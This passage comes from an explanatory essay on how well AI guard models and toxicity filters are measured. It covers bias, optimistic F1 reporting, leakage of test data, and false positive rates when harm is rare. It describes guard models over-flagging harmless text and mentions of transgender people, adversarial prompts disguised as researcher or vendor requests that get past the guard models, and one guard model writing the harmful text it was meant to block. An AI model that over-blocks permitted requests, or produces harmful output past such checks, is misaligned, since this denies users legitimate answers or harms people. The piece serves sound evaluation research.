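Their verdicts on the sentences that no filter had flagged support the same conclusion. About 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which Jigsaw never asked its raters about. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime, political misinformation and sexual content. MD-Judge was closer to the contests, with 75% of its verdicts in a category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups.

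The guard models also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, while the Jigsaw-trained filter did not:

| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Jigsaw-trained filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

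It would be strange for a guard model to have learned this bias from Jigsaw's labels, since the classifier trained directly on those labels doesn't show it here. Stranisci and colleagues' figures are also more mixed than their conclusion that all the filters and guard models over-flag marginalised groups. The list of slurs also flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people somewhat less often than mentions of men.

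The sample may explain part of the gap for transgender people. The percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, and the list of sexual words flagged many of them. If more of the transgender mentions came from pornographic pages, a guard model with a rule against sexual content would flag more of them even if it treated the word "transgender" as harmless. Separating these causes would require comparing sentences that differ only in the group they mention, much as Jigsaw did with its template sentences.

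Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but much of that agreement would have arisen by chance because both kept most sentences (kappa was 0.46).

These percentages do not mean that guard models are wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 500 are harder than ordinary web text. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text in a training corpus against the harm of removing it, whereas each guard model classified the sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot. Someone could reasonably keep an advertisement for cannabis sweets in a corpus and still not want a chatbot to help write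 it. The researchers describe the annotation as a first-pass audit.

### One F1 score, several thresholds

Jigsaw's contests mostly used ROC AUC, but developers of guard models usually headline F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

AUC's main weakness for anyone deploying a model is that it doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. F1 does, but some developers choose the threshold after seeing the test results. ShieldGemma's report, for example, gives "optimal F1", the highest score that any threshold would produce. A company that deploys the model has to set the threshold without knowing the labels of future messages, so it will probably get a lower F1.

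Another team's results show how much worse. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) lists F1 scores for many guard models, including the two smaller ShieldGemma models. The table compares these two models' scores with Google's figures, all in percent. ToxicChat is the collection of real chatbot prompts that Intel also used for its toxicity classifier.

| Model | Test | Google's optimal F1 | F1 in Sai and colleagues' table |
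|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | ToxicChat | 70.4 | 6.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | OpenAI Moderation | 81.2 | 13.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | ToxicChat | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | OpenAI Moderation | 82.1 | 78.6 |

The most likely cause is that the smaller model ranks prompts well but gives most harmful ones a probability below 0.5, so the usual threshold misses them. This would not have affected AUC, which depends only on the ranking. Differences in the prompt template or dataset version could also contribute.

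The Qwen team made a similar choice by giving Qwen3Guard two modes. Strict mode counts "controversial" text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests of prompts, but this average uses the better mode's score on each test. On ToxicChat, loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9, while on Aegis, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. Using either mode on all seven tests would give an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard.

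Copying results between papers adds further errors. Sai and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 99.5 on Aegis, but the Qwen team reports 71.5. The Qwen team's figure for the model on another test, SimpleSafetyTests, is 99.5, so someone may have copied a number from the wrong column. This could hardly have happened on Kaggle, because one server scored every entry against the same labels.

### Familiar datasets

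Kaggle also kept the test labels secret. Guard-model developers mostly test on public datasets, and often train on other parts of the same datasets. Sai and colleagues trained their model on 127,000 examples from four dataset families: WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. Five of their ten tests came from those families.

Using separate parts of a dataset for training and testing is legitimate, but it tests a model on the kind of text and labels it has already seen. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, make the effect visible. They trained three versions of one guard model, each on a different dataset, and tested every version on all three. F1 scores are in percent:

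| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the version trained on the same dataset beat the others by 6 to 15 points. This gap could arise even without test items leaking into the training data, because the datasets contain different kinds of prompts and their annotators followed different rules about what counts as unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard's developers found such conflicts between their own sources and removed about 10% of their data to make the labels more consistent.

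A developer can also measure leakage directly by searching the training data for test items. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts they used for testing overlapped with their training data, as did 10.0% of the S-Eval attacks and 3.2% of ToxicChat. They also flagged NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 because its training data overlaps the Aegis 2.0 test sets. Nemotron had the highest F1 on the Aegis prompts, but the next best score was close (0.87 to 0.86), so the overlap doesn't seem to have helped it much.

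YuFeng-XGuard has a much larger advantage on S-Eval, which its developers used as a main training source. Both sizes of the model caught 95% of the S-Eval attacks in Oblakov and colleagues' comparison, while the next best of the 15 models in their main table caught 80%. The comparison doesn't show whether YuFeng-XGuard was trained on the same attacks or only similar ones.

### A large fall on new prompts

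*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young considers this gap consistent with test prompts having leaked into the training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

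About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that rarely flags anything therefore gets many public prompts right and almost no new ones, even if nothing has leaked. Young also reports how many harmful prompts each model caught overall, which is enough to estimate detection separately for each set. The estimates below assume that each model correctly passed all 10 harmless new prompts.

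| Guard model | Reported fall in accuracy, in points | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 57 | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 46 | 85% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 38 | 83% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 28 | 34% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 26 | 22% | 19% |

Nearly all of Llama Guard 3's reported drop in accuracy disappears. It missed most harmful prompts of both kinds, and the harmless public prompts had raised its accuracy. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 remain large, so the mix of prompts can't explain them.

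Leakage might explain the gap between guard models' results on public and new prompts, but so might the style of the new prompts. The public prompts often state a harmful aim openly, such as asking for a program that hijacks other people's computers. Young wrote many of the new ones as requests from researchers or business staff. In one, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. A guard model could pass this request because it detects no broken rule, and a company that has such vendors might agree with that decision. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed with one another very closely (kappa = 0.89), but they weren't applying each guard model's own policy.

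The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and it favours attacks that its author expected to work. These limits can't explain a fall of more than 50 points, but they make 29% a poor estimate of how well Qwen3Guard handles new attacks in general.

Nine months later, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts, and Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 88.4%. This shows that Qwen3Guard didn't fail every later test, but the prompts came from existing public datasets, the unsafe ones from S-Eval and the safe ones from WildChat. If S-Eval prompts had leaked into Qwen3Guard's training data, the leak would have raised its score. However, Wu and colleagues had three other language models relabel the prompts, so remembering the original labels would have helped less.

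Results for the same model can also differ widely between studies. In Young's study, Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of harmful prompts and flagged 3% of harmless ones, while in Huang and colleagues' tests it caught 96% and flagged 43%. The choice of prompts and the way researchers run the model and read its answers could both contribute to a difference that large. In Young's study, for example, Nemotron Safety Guard answered about 14% of the prompts like an ordinary chatbot instead of classifying them, sometimes producing the harmful text it was supposed to stop.

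Setting aside a test until the model is finished avoids some of these doubts. Oblakov and colleagues reserved 156 Russian conversations, ran their finished model on them once and changed nothing afterwards. The model wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 harmless chatbot replies, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets used during development. The reserved replies were mostly role-play, which probably made them harder, so the difference isn't simply overfitting. Still, results from the development sets alone would not have revealed this weakness. Kaggle's private leaderboard serves the same purpose, but Oblakov and colleagues held the labels themselves, so readers have to trust that they used the reserved set only once.

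### When harm is rare

Most of these test sets contain a far higher proportion of harmful text than a chatbot normally receives. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. A guard model that caught 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.93 on that mixture.

Suppose a company runs the same model on a million messages, of which 1% are harmful. The model flags 9,000 harmful messages and 49,500 harmless ones, and its F1 falls to 0.26. If the company blocks every flagged message, it blocks more than five harmless messages for each harmful one. To catch 90% of the harmful messages with even half of its flags correct, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%.

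In *Toxicity Detection for Free* (NeurIPS 2024), Hu, Piet and colleagues argue that even a 5% false alarm rate would be unacceptable because so many ordinary users would lose access to answers. They suspected that companies tolerate very few false alarms, so they set each detector's threshold to flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts and measured how many toxic prompts it still caught.

MULI detects toxic prompts using the chatbot itself instead of a separate guard model. Before a chatbot writes the first word of its answer, it calculates a score for every possible first token. "Sorry" and "Cannot" tend to get higher scores after a toxic prompt, even when the chatbot answers it. MULI uses a simple linear classifier to combine these scores. This takes almost no extra computation, and the check finishes before the user sees any text.

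The table takes the detection rates that Hu and colleagues measured on ToxicChat and applies them to the same million messages. For Llama Guard, they tested the original version.

| Detector | False positive rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 4,972 | 9,900 | 33% |
| MULI | 1% | 8,122 | 9,900 | 45% |
| Llama Guard | 0.1% | 525 | 990 | 35% |
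| MULI | 0.1% | 4,254 | 990 | 81% |

At their best thresholds, the two detectors had similar accuracies on ToxicChat, 97.7% and 95.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, MULI caught eight times as many harmful messages as the other detector. Keeping false alarms that rare meant that even MULI missed more than half of the harmful messages.

MULI had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on another part of ToxicChat. When Hu and colleagues trained it on a different collection of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 33% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at the same false positive rate, still far more than Llama Guard's 5%. Results also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 6% on ToxicChat but 64% on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has fewer ambiguous prompts.

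Some later tests have adopted the measure. The 2025 PromptShield paper reports its prompt-injection detector's detection rates at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. In evaluations of general guard models, Islam and colleagues and Sai and colleagues compare the models by F1. Wu and colleagues define the false positive rate and explain why it matters, but also use F1 for their main comparison.

Oblakov and colleagues do report false positive rates, though at each model's usual threshold. The median across their 35 models was 22.7%, which would produce about 225,000 false alarms on the million messages. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer, because several of their test sets contain harmless questions about dangerous subjects, chosen to provoke mistakes.

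A false positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to measure because it requires so many harmless examples. ToxicChat's test set has 4,721, so Hu and colleagues' threshold depended on the four or five harmless prompts with the highest scores, and one wrong label could have moved it. *TRACE* has only about 860 safe prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of about 0.12%.
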